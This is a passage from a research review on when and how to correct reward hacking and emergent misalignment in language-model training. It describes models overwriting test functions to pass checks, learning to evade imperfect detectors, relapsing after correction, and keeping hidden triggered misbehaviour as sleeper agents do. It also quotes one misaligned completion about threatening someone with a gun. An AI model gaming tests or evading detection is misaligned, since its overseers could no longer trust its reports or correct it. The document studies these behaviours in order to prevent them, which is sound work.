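| Time until the behaviour returns | Restore the flawed reward after the correction, and count the steps until the rate reaches a stated level | A model with more hacking left over has a head start |
| Task performance | Share of problems solved when no loophole is available | A model may hack less only because it writes worse code |

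If a branch ends after 50 steps, for example, and the behaviour is still present, its result for the second outcome is "more than 50 steps". Entering it as 50 would make the correction look faster than it was. The third outcome can reveal problems that the first misses. Beigi and colleagues' corrected model hacked in only 3% of its answers, but it relearned to hack within 22 steps.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, published a programming environment that suits such experiments. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the answer, but not that the model can replace this function by writing its own version. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After about 80 to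 100 training steps, every run without a countermeasure produced more hacks than correct solutions per step. At the end of training, the model hacked in about 79% of its answers to test problems.

Wong and colleagues measured two of the four outcomes, hacking and task performance. They tested hacking on problems with the loophole, and varied the name of the testing function to make sure the model had not merely memorised one name. They measured task performance on problems without the loophole, which proved necessary when an AI judge decided which rollouts to penalise. The penalty gave some protection against hacking, but the judge was right only about half of the time and the model learned much less about programming.

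Their results also show why every branch needs to be reported separately. Most of their runs with a countermeasure ended with either no hacking or a hacking rate of 40–60%. With a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, so the average rate of 15% probably describes none of them.

In this environment, the same correction can have different effects at different stages of training. A correct answer earns 3.5 points, including 0.5 for using the right format. An undetected hack also earns 3.5, but the penalty takes 3 points from a detected hack, leaving 0.5, the same as an honest failure in the right format. The training algorithm compares 16 answers to the same problem. If none of them is correct, training with a perfectly accurate penalty doesn't favour honest attempts over hacks. In some runs, Wong and colleagues saw correct answers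 become rarer as hacking spread. A correction that starts at step 180 might therefore work slowly because there are few correct answers left to reward. To check this, researchers can record how many groups of 16 contain at least one correct answer.

### What a small experiment would cost

A 200-step run in this environment takes about three hours on four H200 AI chips. Suppose a team trains five trunk runs and takes snapshots from each at steps 60, 90 and 180, roughly before, during and after the rise in hacking. The team then runs a control and a corrected branch from every snapshot for 50 steps each, which makes 30 branches. Without the snapshots, the team would have to train each branch from the beginning.

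| Part of the experiment | Steps with branching | Steps from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Five trunk runs | 1,000 | none |
| Ten branches from step 60 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Ten branches from step 90 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Ten branches from step 180 | 500 | 2,300 |
| Total | 2,500 | 4,800 |
| Time | about 37 hours | about 72 hours |

Branching roughly halves the cost. It also gives a better comparison, because without exact reproducibility, two runs from scratch would differ by step 60. Wong and colleagues paid about $60 for a run of three and a half hours on five chips, and at that price the branched experiment would cost about $500. Manifund's funding page for the original project, *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, lists about $7,000 for renting chips.

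If runs were exactly reproducible, the team could skip 600 steps, because the trunk run already contains the control branches from steps 60 and 90 and the first 20 steps of the one from step 180. The remaining 1,900 steps would take about 28 hours at normal speed, or roughly 32 to 41 hours with the slowdown that Hu and colleagues report for deterministic mode. That mode would therefore add little to the total time and might reduce it. The team might first have to adapt the environment, which uses its own modified copy of verl.

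The plan has some weak points. The branches from step 180 run to step 230, so the learning-rate schedule and the supply of problems have to extend beyond the usual 200 steps. The control branches from step 60 end at step 110, when hacking may have only just taken over, and longer runs from step 60 would show the effect of early correction more clearly. The budget also doesn't cover measuring how long the behaviour takes to return. Restoring the flawed reward for another 50 steps in each of the 15 corrected branches would add 750 steps, or about 11 hours.

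Five trunk runs are also very few. If the correction had the same effect early and late, the measured late effect would still be smaller than the early one in all five runs one time in 32 by chance, and all five would agree in one direction or the other one time in 16. A sixth run, with its branches, would add 500 steps (seven and a half hours) and reduce the probability that all the runs agree by chance, in either direction, to one in 32.

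A team with more money can either repeat the branches or train more trunk runs. Running each pair three times, as Truong did, would bring the total to 5,500 steps. The same number of steps would cover 11 trunk runs with one pair per snapshot. If σ²_trunk is the variance of the effect between trunk runs and σ²_continuation the variance between repeats, the average effect has variance σ²_trunk/5 + σ²_continuation/15 in the first design and (σ²_trunk + σ²_continuation)/11 in the second. The second design is more precise whenever σ²_trunk is more than about 22% of σ²_continuation, but it can't separate the two variances. A sensible compromise is to repeat the branches on one or two trunk runs and use the remaining steps for new trunk runs.

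To check whether a result is specific to overwritten tests, a team needs a different environment, not more runs of the same one. One option is the second environment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, where the same model has medical conversations and earns part of its reward for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

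## Is the same correction weaker once a behaviour is established?

In the video-language experiment mentioned earlier, the most direct test so far, the same penalty worked less well the later it began. The test used one model, one penalty and 50 steps of correction, and a longer run in the same study suggests that late correction may be slow rather than impossible. The way reinforcement learning scores answers also gives reason to expect weak correction when nearly every answer is a hack, but the same reasoning applies when hacks are very rare.

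### A model that ignores the order of events

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Zekun Xu trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for using the required format. This reward doesn't require the model to follow the video, so the model can learn to rely on the wording of the question or on a single frame.

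To measure this shortcut, Xu used 640 multiple-choice questions about the order or progression of events, none from the training data. The model answered each question twice, once with the normal video and once with its frames in random order. The shortcut score is the share of questions on which the two answers matched. A score of 1 means frame order never affected the answer. With five options per question, a model that guessed at random on the shuffled videos would score about 0.2.

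Without a penalty, the score stayed at 0.75–0.78 until about step 16, rose sharply between steps 16 and 24, and levelled off near 0.91. A second seed produced almost the same curve.

The penalty subtracts λ from the reward whenever an answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling. For the timing test, Xu set λ to 1 and started three 50-step branches from the unpenalised run.

| Start of the penalty | Score at the start | Score under the penalty |
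|---|---|---|
| Before onset | 0.75–0.78 | 0.60 at the end |
| At onset | between 0.78 and 0.91 | about 0.74–0.78 at the end |
| After the score had levelled off | about 0.91 | about 0.78–0.88 throughout |

The original run continued without a penalty to step 500, so it can serve as the control.

### Was the late penalty really weaker?

The branches started from different scores, so their final scores alone don't show whether the late penalty was weaker. The early branch fell by 0.15–0.18 from its starting score, and the late branch fell by 0.03–0.13 from its own. The early penalty divided the odds of an unchanged answer by 2.0–2.4 and the late penalty by 1.4–2.9, so by this measure the late penalty may have worked just as well.

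The early penalty looks much more effective than the late one when compared with the control. Without a penalty, the early model's score would have risen to about 0.91, so the penalty lowered it by about 0.31. The late penalty lowered the score by only 0.03–0.13. The early penalty reduced the odds by a factor of 6.7, and the late penalty by a factor of 1.4–2.9. This comparison matters to a developer deciding when to act, because it counts the rise that the early penalty prevented. But it doesn't show that the behaviour had become entrenched, since the late model may have resisted correction no more than the early one did and only started from a higher score.

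Another of Xu's runs, which had the same penalty from the first step, makes the early result harder to interpret. It should have done at least as well as the branch that started just before onset, but its score climbed to about 0.89, nearly as high as without a penalty, and only later fell to 0.67. Starting the penalty early was therefore not enough to prevent the shortcut. Each condition had only one run, so the difference between the two early starts may be due to chance. Restarting from a saved state may also have changed something besides the penalty, as in the confounds discussed earlier.

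The same run is the best reason to think that late correction is slower rather than impossible. A penalty of the same strength lowered its score from 0.89 to 0.67, but that run lasted 150 steps and the late branch only 50. The models also differed, because one had formed the shortcut despite the penalty and the other without it. The obvious next experiment is to continue the late branch for another 100 steps.

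The penalty also lets the model gain reward by getting questions wrong. With λ at 1, a correct answer that survives shuffling earns nothing, while a wrong answer in the right format still earns 0.1. Xu reports accuracy for the three full-length runs, so readers can work out what replaced the penalised answers.

| λ | Shortcut score | Correct and unchanged by shuffling | Correct and changed by shuffling | All correct answers |
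|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 78% | 4% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 47% | 14% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 38% | 17% | 55% |

With λ at 1, the share of correct answers that survived shuffling fell by 31 percentage points. The share that depended on the order of the frames rose by only 10 points, and the other 21 points were lost accuracy. Xu attributes this loss to the penalty removing accuracy gained through the shortcut. This may be partly true, but the reward also directly favoured wrong answers. The timing test relies on the shortcut score alone, so we can't tell whether the early branch learned to watch more carefully or just answered worse.

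### When a penalty has nothing to compare

Most of these studies train with GRPO, which gives each attempt credit by comparing its reward with those of other attempts at the same task. SimHack copies this rule. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines a weakness of the method. If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every credit is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

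Suppose that, with a penalty in place, every hack earns one reward and every honest answer earns another. A group can then discourage hacking only if it contains both. If the model hacks with probability *p* and makes *G* independent attempts, all of them are hacks with probability *p*^*G* and none is with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

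A mixed group also has more effect the more evenly it is split. In a group of *G* attempts with *k* hacks, each honest answer gets a credit of √(*k*/(*G* − *k*)), so the honest answers' credits add up to √(*k*(*G* − *k*)). For 16 attempts, that total is 8 when half are honest and 3.9 when only one is. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows, for a simplified version of GRPO, that the strength of the training signal grows with this total. The table gives both quantities for groups of 16, with the average signal as a percentage of its value at a hack rate of 50%.

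| Hack rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 28% | 15% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 97% | 78% |
| 99% | 15% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

A penalty therefore has little effect when the hack almost never or almost always appears. This does less harm when the hack is rare, because a hack that never appears can't earn reward either. When the hack is common, a larger penalty wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out its size.

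Correcting a saturated behaviour might therefore look like an onset in reverse. The signal is almost ten times as strong at a hack rate of 99% as at 99.9%, so the rate might hardly move for a long time and then fall quickly. If an experiment runs for a short, fixed time, it could end before the rate falls, and a slow correction would look like a failed one.

### Do real models reach that point?

Most of the plateaus reported so far are too low for this effect to matter much, at least if the hack rate is similar on every task. The rate was about 65% in Beigi and colleagues' model and 79% in Wong and colleagues', so at least 97% of groups of 16 would be mixed. Xu's penalty would have applied to 78% of answers at the plateau, so a lack of mixed groups doesn't obviously explain its weak late effect. Beigi and colleagues cut hacking from 40% to 6% in 20 steps, but nearly every group is also mixed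 at 40%, so their result is little evidence about correction at 99%.

But an average can hide differences between tasks. If a model always hacks on 80% of problems and never on the rest, its average rate is 80% but no group is mixed. Differences between tasks always push the share of mixed groups below what the average suggests. These differences can be large in practice. On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, He and colleagues found that 28–45% of groups had no usable signal. Anyone comparing early and late penalties should therefore record the share of mixed groups directly.

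Researchers can also fix a shortage of mixed groups. He and colleagues included invented rewards when calculating the average and standard deviation, which reduced the share of groups without a signal to 11–18%. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) addressed groups in which every answer earned the same high reward. Adding constructed wrong answers with plausible reasoning errors worked best of the remedies it compared. The equivalent for reward hacking would be to add an honest solution to a group that contains only hacks.

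Researchers could test this by running the same penalty from a saturated snapshot, with and without added honest solutions. If the additions made the late correction as fast as the early one, that would suggest it had been slow only because the model lacked honest solutions to compare with its hacks. If the late correction remained slow, that would be better evidence that the behaviour itself had become resistant to correction.

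The predictions could change if the detector behind the penalty misses some hacks. If it misses 10% of them at random, about 81% of groups made up entirely of hacks will contain both caught and missed hacks, and the training step will favour the missed ones. If the missed hacks have something in common, the model may learn to evade the detector.

Tasks also share the model's weights, so a mixed group of attempts on one task can change behaviour on a task where every attempt is a hack. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this sharing with 64 multiplication problems and a transformer of about 100,000 weights. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. This share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, because the other 63 problems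 discouraged it. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between seeds. With separate parameters for each problem, the share no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

The same sharing could make a late penalty more effective. If a model uses one trick on every task, such as overwriting the test function, a few mixed groups might weaken the trick on all of them. Li and colleagues' equations also imply that training can strengthen a wrong answer early and weaken it later, as the model's overall success rate rises. The pressure on a hack can therefore change during a run even if the reward stays the same.

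### The pull of a reward that is still flawed

A penalty usually works alongside the flawed reward, which goes on favouring hacks. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how strong that pull is. They assume that the program checking the answers accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If *a* is the share of answers it accepts and *q* is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, then the log-odds of *q* change at the rate

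*a*(1 − *a*)(*L* + *qD*).

*D* measures how much the weight changes that would make hacks more probable differ from those that would make correct answers more probable, and is never negative. *L* can be positive or negative, and is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers.

The term *qD* grows as hacks take over the accepted answers, which is another reason a late penalty might be weaker. But the factor *a*(1 − *a*) shrinks when the program accepts nearly everything. If *L* is zero and *D* stays constant, the pull is 0.025*D* when half of the answers pass and 10% of those are hacks. It rises to 0.09*D* when 86% pass and 75% of those are hacks, then drops to 0.01*D* when both figures reach 99%. On these assumptions, the pull is greatest partway through the takeover. The analysis idealises training by leaving out GRPO's rescaling,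 which would make the final drop less steep.

Replacing the flawed reward with the true one, as Beigi and colleagues did, removes this pull completely, but a penalty that takes away only part of a hack's reward leaves some of the pull in place. Two experiments that both correct reward hacking at a late stage could therefore give very different results for reasons unrelated to how entrenched the hacking is.

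Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the flawed scores can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. This limit applies even to early corrections, so a reliable correction at any stage needs some outside information about which answers are really correct.

### Removing the examples before hacking begins

Khalifa and colleagues compared several ways to use such information in their number puzzle. They used one of the two models whose hacking had peaked at 80–90%. It had been fine-tuned on worked solutions that included a few hacks, but its hack rate was still near zero when reinforcement learning began.

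The earliest countermeasure was to delete the hacks from the worked solutions before fine-tuning and then run the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other method.

The other countermeasures acted during reinforcement learning. All of them brought hacking below 20%, but their effects on honest performance differed:

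- **Penalties** took away 25%, 50% or 75% of a hack's reward. The larger ones suppressed hacking more effectively, and the model continued to get better at the puzzles.
- **Instructions not to tamper with the tests** suppressed hacking faster. But with a mild wording the model solved only about 40% of the puzzles, and with a strict wording its success rate fell to zero.
- **Inoculation prompting** told the model during training that it could exploit the loophole, then left this out when testing it. The model hacked in nearly all its training answers and almost never afterwards. Its honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered.

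The experiment doesn't test whether early correction works better than late correction. Filtering and penalties are different remedies, and the penalties also began early, at the first step of reinforcement learning. A fair test of timing would start the same penalty at the first step in one branch and after hacking had levelled off in another.

The experiment does show that acting before any misbehaviour is visible can matter a great deal. The mixed-group formula helps explain why filtering has an advantage at that stage. Khalifa and colleagues used groups of eight, so at a hack rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups would contain a hack. A penalty would therefore almost never apply until hacking spread, whereas filtering removes the examples that make it likely to spread. Even with the penalties, a hack also earned more reward than an honest failure, so the penalties could favour honesty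 only when the model solved some of the puzzles.

Filtering may need to be thorough, because removing some of the bad examples may only delay hacking in some models. In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. In Llama-3.2-3B, a lower share of hacks delayed the onset, but the hack rate eventually reached about 80% at all three shares. In Qwen2.5-3B, a 5% share also lowered the plateau to about 19%, compared with roughly 45–52% at the higher shares.

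Filtering requires developers to check a fixed set of solutions once, while a penalty requires a detector that runs throughout training. In this puzzle, though, the detector only has to flag edits the model shouldn't have made. Either method could be much less reliable in tasks where hacks are harder to recognise.

### Two routes to the same setting

If late correction is weaker, one possible reason is hysteresis, where returning to earlier training conditions doesn't bring back the earlier behaviour. Xu describes the rise and fall of the shortcut score as "hysteresis-like", but only by analogy. A proper test would raise the penalty, lower it again, and check whether the score at the same penalty level differed between the two phases.

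Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, came closer to such a test, using preference training. This method trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. Pollanen treats a higher value of β, a training setting, as stronger pressure to follow the preferences, although in the usual derivation a higher value holds the model closer to its starting point. The comparison doesn't depend on which description is right.

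Pollanen trained a 7-billion-parameter model by two routes, using five seeds for each. One route used a β of 0.01 for 200 steps. The other used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200, so both ended at the same setting.

The models were then scored on three logic problems. The score is positive when the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. The direct route averaged +0.29 and the detour −0.12, and the detour was worse with all five seeds. The detour also scored lower on following a required format (−1.02 against −0.76) and on resisting false claims (−1.71 against −0.75), though the last difference was not statistically significant.

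However, the direct route had only half as much training. The damage may have come from the extra 200 steps rather than from training at a β of 0.02, and there was no run of 400 steps at 0.01 to rule this out. Pollanen's main series of runs gives some reason to suspect the extra steps. After 200 steps with a single seed, the logic score was +0.04 at a β of 0.01 and −0.02 at 0.02, so the higher setting had done little harm by itself. But scores near these settings vary a lot between seeds, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

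Even with the missing control, the result would concern an ability the model lost, whereas entrenchment concerns a behaviour it keeps. The result would show that restoring a training setting isn't always enough to undo the effects of changing it. Pollanen tried only one length of time at the higher setting, so the result wouldn't show that those effects become harder to undo with time. To test that, researchers would need to vary the time spent at the higher setting while keeping the total number of steps the same.

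### Starting at the beginning is not always best

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied timing much earlier in a model's development. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens of text. The models saw only safe text until 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through training, when the researchers introduced harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusals. In one version they also marked harmful text with a special tag. Another model saw only safe text throughout.

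With ordinary text generation, the models that began this safety training after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never had it was the least safe. Starting at 20% gave the best result after further training on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken the effect of safety training. But the earliest start was best when the researchers used the tag to steer the model, by discarding partial answers that the model predicted were likely to lead to harmful text.

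Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before it learns what to refuse. The tag, by contrast, may work better when the model has had more time to associate it with harmful material. They didn't test either explanation.

The models that started earlier also saw more safety material, since a start at 60% leaves only 40% of training for it. The amount can't explain the whole pattern, because the model with the most material was not the safest under ordinary generation. But it could account for part of the differences. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same amount of safety material and vary only the timing.

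These models also had no established bad habit when safety training began, so the study is about preventing harmful behaviour, not correcting it. Like Chen and colleagues' experiment, it supports including more than one early starting point. Xu's two early starts, at the first step and shortly before onset, also gave different results, and using only one would have led to a simpler conclusion.

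## Does stopping the behaviour remove what the model has learned?

A correction can suppress a misbehaviour, so that the model stops doing it, or remove it, so that the model also loses whatever made it possible. The timing experiments described so far mostly measured suppression. Xu's shortcut score, for example, measures how much a penalty reduced the shortcut, but not how quickly the shortcut would return once the penalty ended.

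### Seven branches from one snapshot

Beigi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a behaviour can be suppressed without removing what the model has learned. They copied their 14-billion-parameter coding model near step 180, when it hacked in 40% of its answers and its combined score on their direct questions was about 0.74. They then continued training the copies under different rewards, without telling the model that anything had changed.

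Under the true reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. The share of programs that passed both the flawed and the complete tests recovered towards 49%. But the model could still explain the exploits, and its direct-question score stayed near 0.73 and ended at 0.71. In another branch, the flawed reward returned after 80 steps, and the model relapsed, reaching the threshold in 22 steps compared with 164 the first time.

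Three more branches kept the flawed tests, but each closed two of the three loopholes, and the model shifted its hacking to the one left open. After 60 steps, it used the always-equal object in 61% of answers in the branch where that still worked. The equivalent figures were 54% for the settings file and 49% for the early shutdown. The model became better at explaining the remaining exploit 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more often. A developer who patches only the loopholes seen so far could therefore end up with more hacking than before. When the researchers closed all three loopholes, the direct-question score still ended at 0.73.

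The last branch received random numbers as rewards. Within 70 steps, its direct-question score fell towards 0.15, the level of an honest model, while 4–7% of its answers still looked like hacks. Compared with random reward, the true reward left less hacking but more knowledge of how to hack, so the hack rate isn't a reliable measure of that knowledge. Random reward isn't a practical remedy, because it doesn't train the model to write good programs and may have made it worse at answering questions of any kind. The researchers didn't restore the flawed reward in this branch, so we don't know whether hacking would have returned more slowly.

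### How much does the quick relapse prove?

The comparison between 22 and 164 steps exaggerates the effect of the model's history, because the corrected model started its relapse with a hack rate of 3% and 260 steps of programming practice, whereas the original model started from scratch.

Beigi and colleagues' forecasts, described earlier, allow a fairer comparison. Before the onset, models that had a high direct-question score but still rarely hacked typically reached a hacking rate of 37% within 20 steps. The corrected model also had a high score and reached 25% in 22 steps, so it relapsed no faster than a model about to start hacking for the first time. Eighty steps of training on the true reward seem to have returned it to a point shortly before the onset rather than to the beginning of training.

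A model can learn a skill quickly even if it has never trained on it directly. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on complete games but excluded every reply to check from the training loss. When they added those moves back to the loss, the models needed at most 7.5% as much data as a new model to reach a set level of skill at answering check, counting the data used to restart the optimiser. They had already picked up part of the skill from the rest of the games. To show that a model's hacking history speeds up its relapse, researchers would need to compare it with an equally well-trained model that never hacked, which Beigi and colleagues did not do.

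It's also unclear whether developers should want the direct-question score to fall, because a model that can explain how a bad program might pass a test would be useful for reviewing code. The safety problem is how readily the model acts on that knowledge when hacking is rewarded, which the score doesn't measure.

### The missing early branch

These results complicate the claim that late correction is hard, because the true reward quickly suppressed hacking after its onset, though before it had plateaued. If anything had become entrenched by then, it was the knowledge behind the hacking or the ease of returning to it. Measuring only the hack rate would not have detected either.

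We can't tell whether an earlier correction would have left less of the learning in place, because Beigi and colleagues ran no matching branch from before the onset. Step 100 would be a good starting point, since hacking was still rare and the direct-question score was below 0.35. Without any correction, the model needed about 64 more steps from there to reach the threshold. The new branch could use the true reward for 80 steps and then return to the flawed one. If the model took about 64 steps after that return to reach the threshold, the correction had only paused the process. A much longer delay would suggest that the correction had undone some of the earlier learning, and a shorter one that the model had moved closer to hacking even under the true reward.

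The nearest evidence comes from Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned small models on bad advice for 128 to 1,024 steps, then on good advice until the rate of misaligned answers was back near its starting level, and finally on bad advice again. The good advice worked quickly however long the first stage had lasted. But the longer the first stage, the faster the models became misaligned the second time. They found the same pattern when they trained models to give safe answers or to write positive film reviews. This suggests that correcting a model early may remove more of what it has learned than correcting it late, even when both corrections look equally successful.

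The evidence has some weaknesses. Huang and colleagues tested misalignment with only 44 questions and accepted a difference of up to three percentage points as a match, which is little more than one answer. They also looked for a direct trace of the first stage by measuring the probability that the corrected models assigned to the original bad advice. It was higher than the untrained model's, but the corrected models had also been trained on good advice, which could make any text in the same style more probable. In one of three runs, the trace was weaker after 1,024 steps of bad advice than after 128. The faster relearning is therefore better evidence than the trace. All the training was supervised fine-tuning, so the findings may not apply to hacking learned from reward.

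Correction may also seem fast partly because of superficial differences between the good and bad training examples. Rao and colleagues at first found that a few good examples erased misalignment almost at once. After they evened out surface features of the training data while keeping its meaning, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### Models that misbehave only in familiar settings

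A model can also look corrected because the test questions don't resemble the training in which it learned to misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After the full 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the same questions came with an instruction to fill in a code template and format the answer as a Python string, the share of misaligned answers rose to 0.41%, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

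That remainder is small, at about ten of 2,400 answers. Before any correction, coding-style prompts produced misaligned answers about 65% of the time. Ten thousand good examples removed nearly all of the misalignment, even in the setting where it was most likely to appear.

Methods that act during the harmful training left much more of what the model had learned. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good and bad examples in a single dataset, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. With the code template, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

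They also tested inoculation prompting by training GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, written by another model, with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly. When the test included the instruction, 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle, inoculation prompting allowed hacking during training and left almost none afterwards, but they measured that low rate without the permission to hack, so it is unclear what similar wording would bring back.

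Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code did not cause similar misalignment when the user had asked for the code. Dubiński and colleagues revised this finding by repeating the training with GPT-4.1 and adding an educational framing to the test questions, like the one in the training data. On average, 7.1% of the answers were then misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o, so the effect depends strongly on the model.

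Hubinger and colleagues deliberately produced hidden behaviour of this kind in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Dubiński and colleagues' models learned their triggers without anyone planting them, by associating ordinary features of the training data with bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2025 study of models that had learned to hack rewards. In that study, safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

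### A behaviour can return while the edit stays

If behavioural tests can miss what remains, we might hope to check for removal inside the model. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, show why this is difficult. They edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters so that the models stopped refusing harmful requests. To do this, they found the direction *d* in the models' activations that goes with refusing, and reduced or removed what the weights write along it. In the simplest version, each relevant weight matrix *W* becomes

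*W*′ = *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*.

The edit cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on a general collection of instructions and answers, only about 0.1% of which were refusals, and the refusal rate rose to 61%. But this training restored only about 1% of what the edit had removed from the weights along the direction *d*. The weights did change along *d*, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the original one, so the models were apparently refusing by a different mechanism.

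Here the behaviour that returned was desirable, but a harmful behaviour could return in the same way. Even if a developer deleted the directions that Beigi and colleagues linked to exploit reasoning, and later confirmed that they were still missing, the model might have started hacking again without them.

The comparison is limited because the models had learned to refuse through extensive training, which may have given them several ways to do it, and a recently learned hack may have fewer. Glass and colleagues also didn't trace how refusal came back. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, refusals stayed at 7%, so whether a behaviour returns depends on the later training. The safest conclusion is that an intact edit doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour.

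### Equal rates, unequal durability

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared how well different corrections for misalignment survive further training. They fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which it gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. They corrected the model in several ways, then trained it on insecure code again.

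| Correction | Misaligned answers after the correction | After 18,000 more insecure examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Short fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| The same, with some attempts starting partway through a bad answer | 1.0% | under 2% |

The first two corrections initially looked almost equally good, but after retraining, one model was misaligned more than twice as often as the other. The third method, PEARL, trains the model to recover after it has begun to misbehave. The researchers suggest that this makes the correction last longer, because ordinary training gives a mostly corrected model little practice at recovering.

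PEARL wasn't always the most durable method. The team also trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. In the 4-billion-parameter version, plain fine-tuning held up better than PEARL after 2,000 more examples of cheating. In the 20-billion-parameter version, the cheating rate rose back to 21.8% even after PEARL.

Cheating can also return without any new examples of it. After plain fine-tuning reduced the larger model's cheating to 5.9%, training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems raised it to 11.1%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found a similar effect in models trained to forget particular facts. Training on harmless sentences brought the facts back, and sentences with a similar grammatical form worked better than sentences on the same topic. Of the three forgetting methods tested, the one that suppressed the facts soonest was also the most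 vulnerable to relearning.

### What a claim of removal needs

To show that a correction removed a behaviour, researchers need to compare the corrected model with one that never learned the behaviour. Research on forgetting already does this. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared treated models with a model retrained without the unwanted data. It found that methods which lower the probability of that data left models much further from the retrained model than methods which try to restore the earlier predictions.

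Branching can supply this reference for reward hacking. Researchers would take a snapshot from before the first hacks, which in Beigi and colleagues' run means before step 40, and train it with the true reward for as many steps as the corrected model has had in total. They would then compare the two models on four measurements:

1. **Behaviour in familiar settings.** Both models answer standard questions and questions that imitate the original training, including its wording, format and tools, with enough answers in each setting to detect rare cases.
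2. **Knowledge and internal signs.** Both models answer direct questions about the exploits, and the researchers measure the related activations. A score of 0.7 means little until we know what the reference model scores.
3. **Time to relapse.** Both models train on the flawed reward again. The researchers count the steps to the threshold from the moment they restore that reward, and also from the point where each model passes the same low rate, such as 5%. The second count removes the head start that leftover hacking gives.
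4. **Behaviour after ordinary training.** Both models train on harmless material, some of it similar in form to the original tasks, and then repeat the first test.

The third measurement also needs a check that the corrected model isn't just quicker to learn anything new. Marosi and Antal checked this by teaching their chess models a scrambled version of the missing rule that was equally hard to learn from scratch. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. For hacking, researchers could open a new loophole of similar difficulty that neither model has seen. If the corrected model starts exploiting the old loophole sooner than the reference model does, but not the new one, it has probably kept something specific to the old hack.

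## Can broad misalignment from fine-tuning be caught before it appears?

Whether developers can stop or change training before a model becomes broadly misaligned depends heavily on what they are training it to do. A model learning to write insecure code often has most of the skill before it shows detectable misalignment, but a model learning to give bad medical advice shows misalignment well before it has finished learning. Researchers have also tried preparing a model before risky training and constraining it during training, but preparation sometimes backfires and constraints can wear off.

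### Stopping early

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* makes the most detailed case for stopping fine-tuning early. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and a second copy of each on secure code. They gave every model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and an AI judge scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). One model trained on secure code finished that sentence with "end the friendship". The copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

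The researchers counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly lower than the same model fine-tuned on secure code. This comparison accounts for the harm that any fine-tuning can do. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this criterion with both seeds, while three other models met it with one. GPT-4o, tested separately, also became misaligned.

For the seven misaligned runs of open models, they searched the saved checkpoints for the last one with no significant difference from the twin.

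| Model | Seed | Last clean step (of 40) | Insecure-code skill already learned |
|---|---|---|---|
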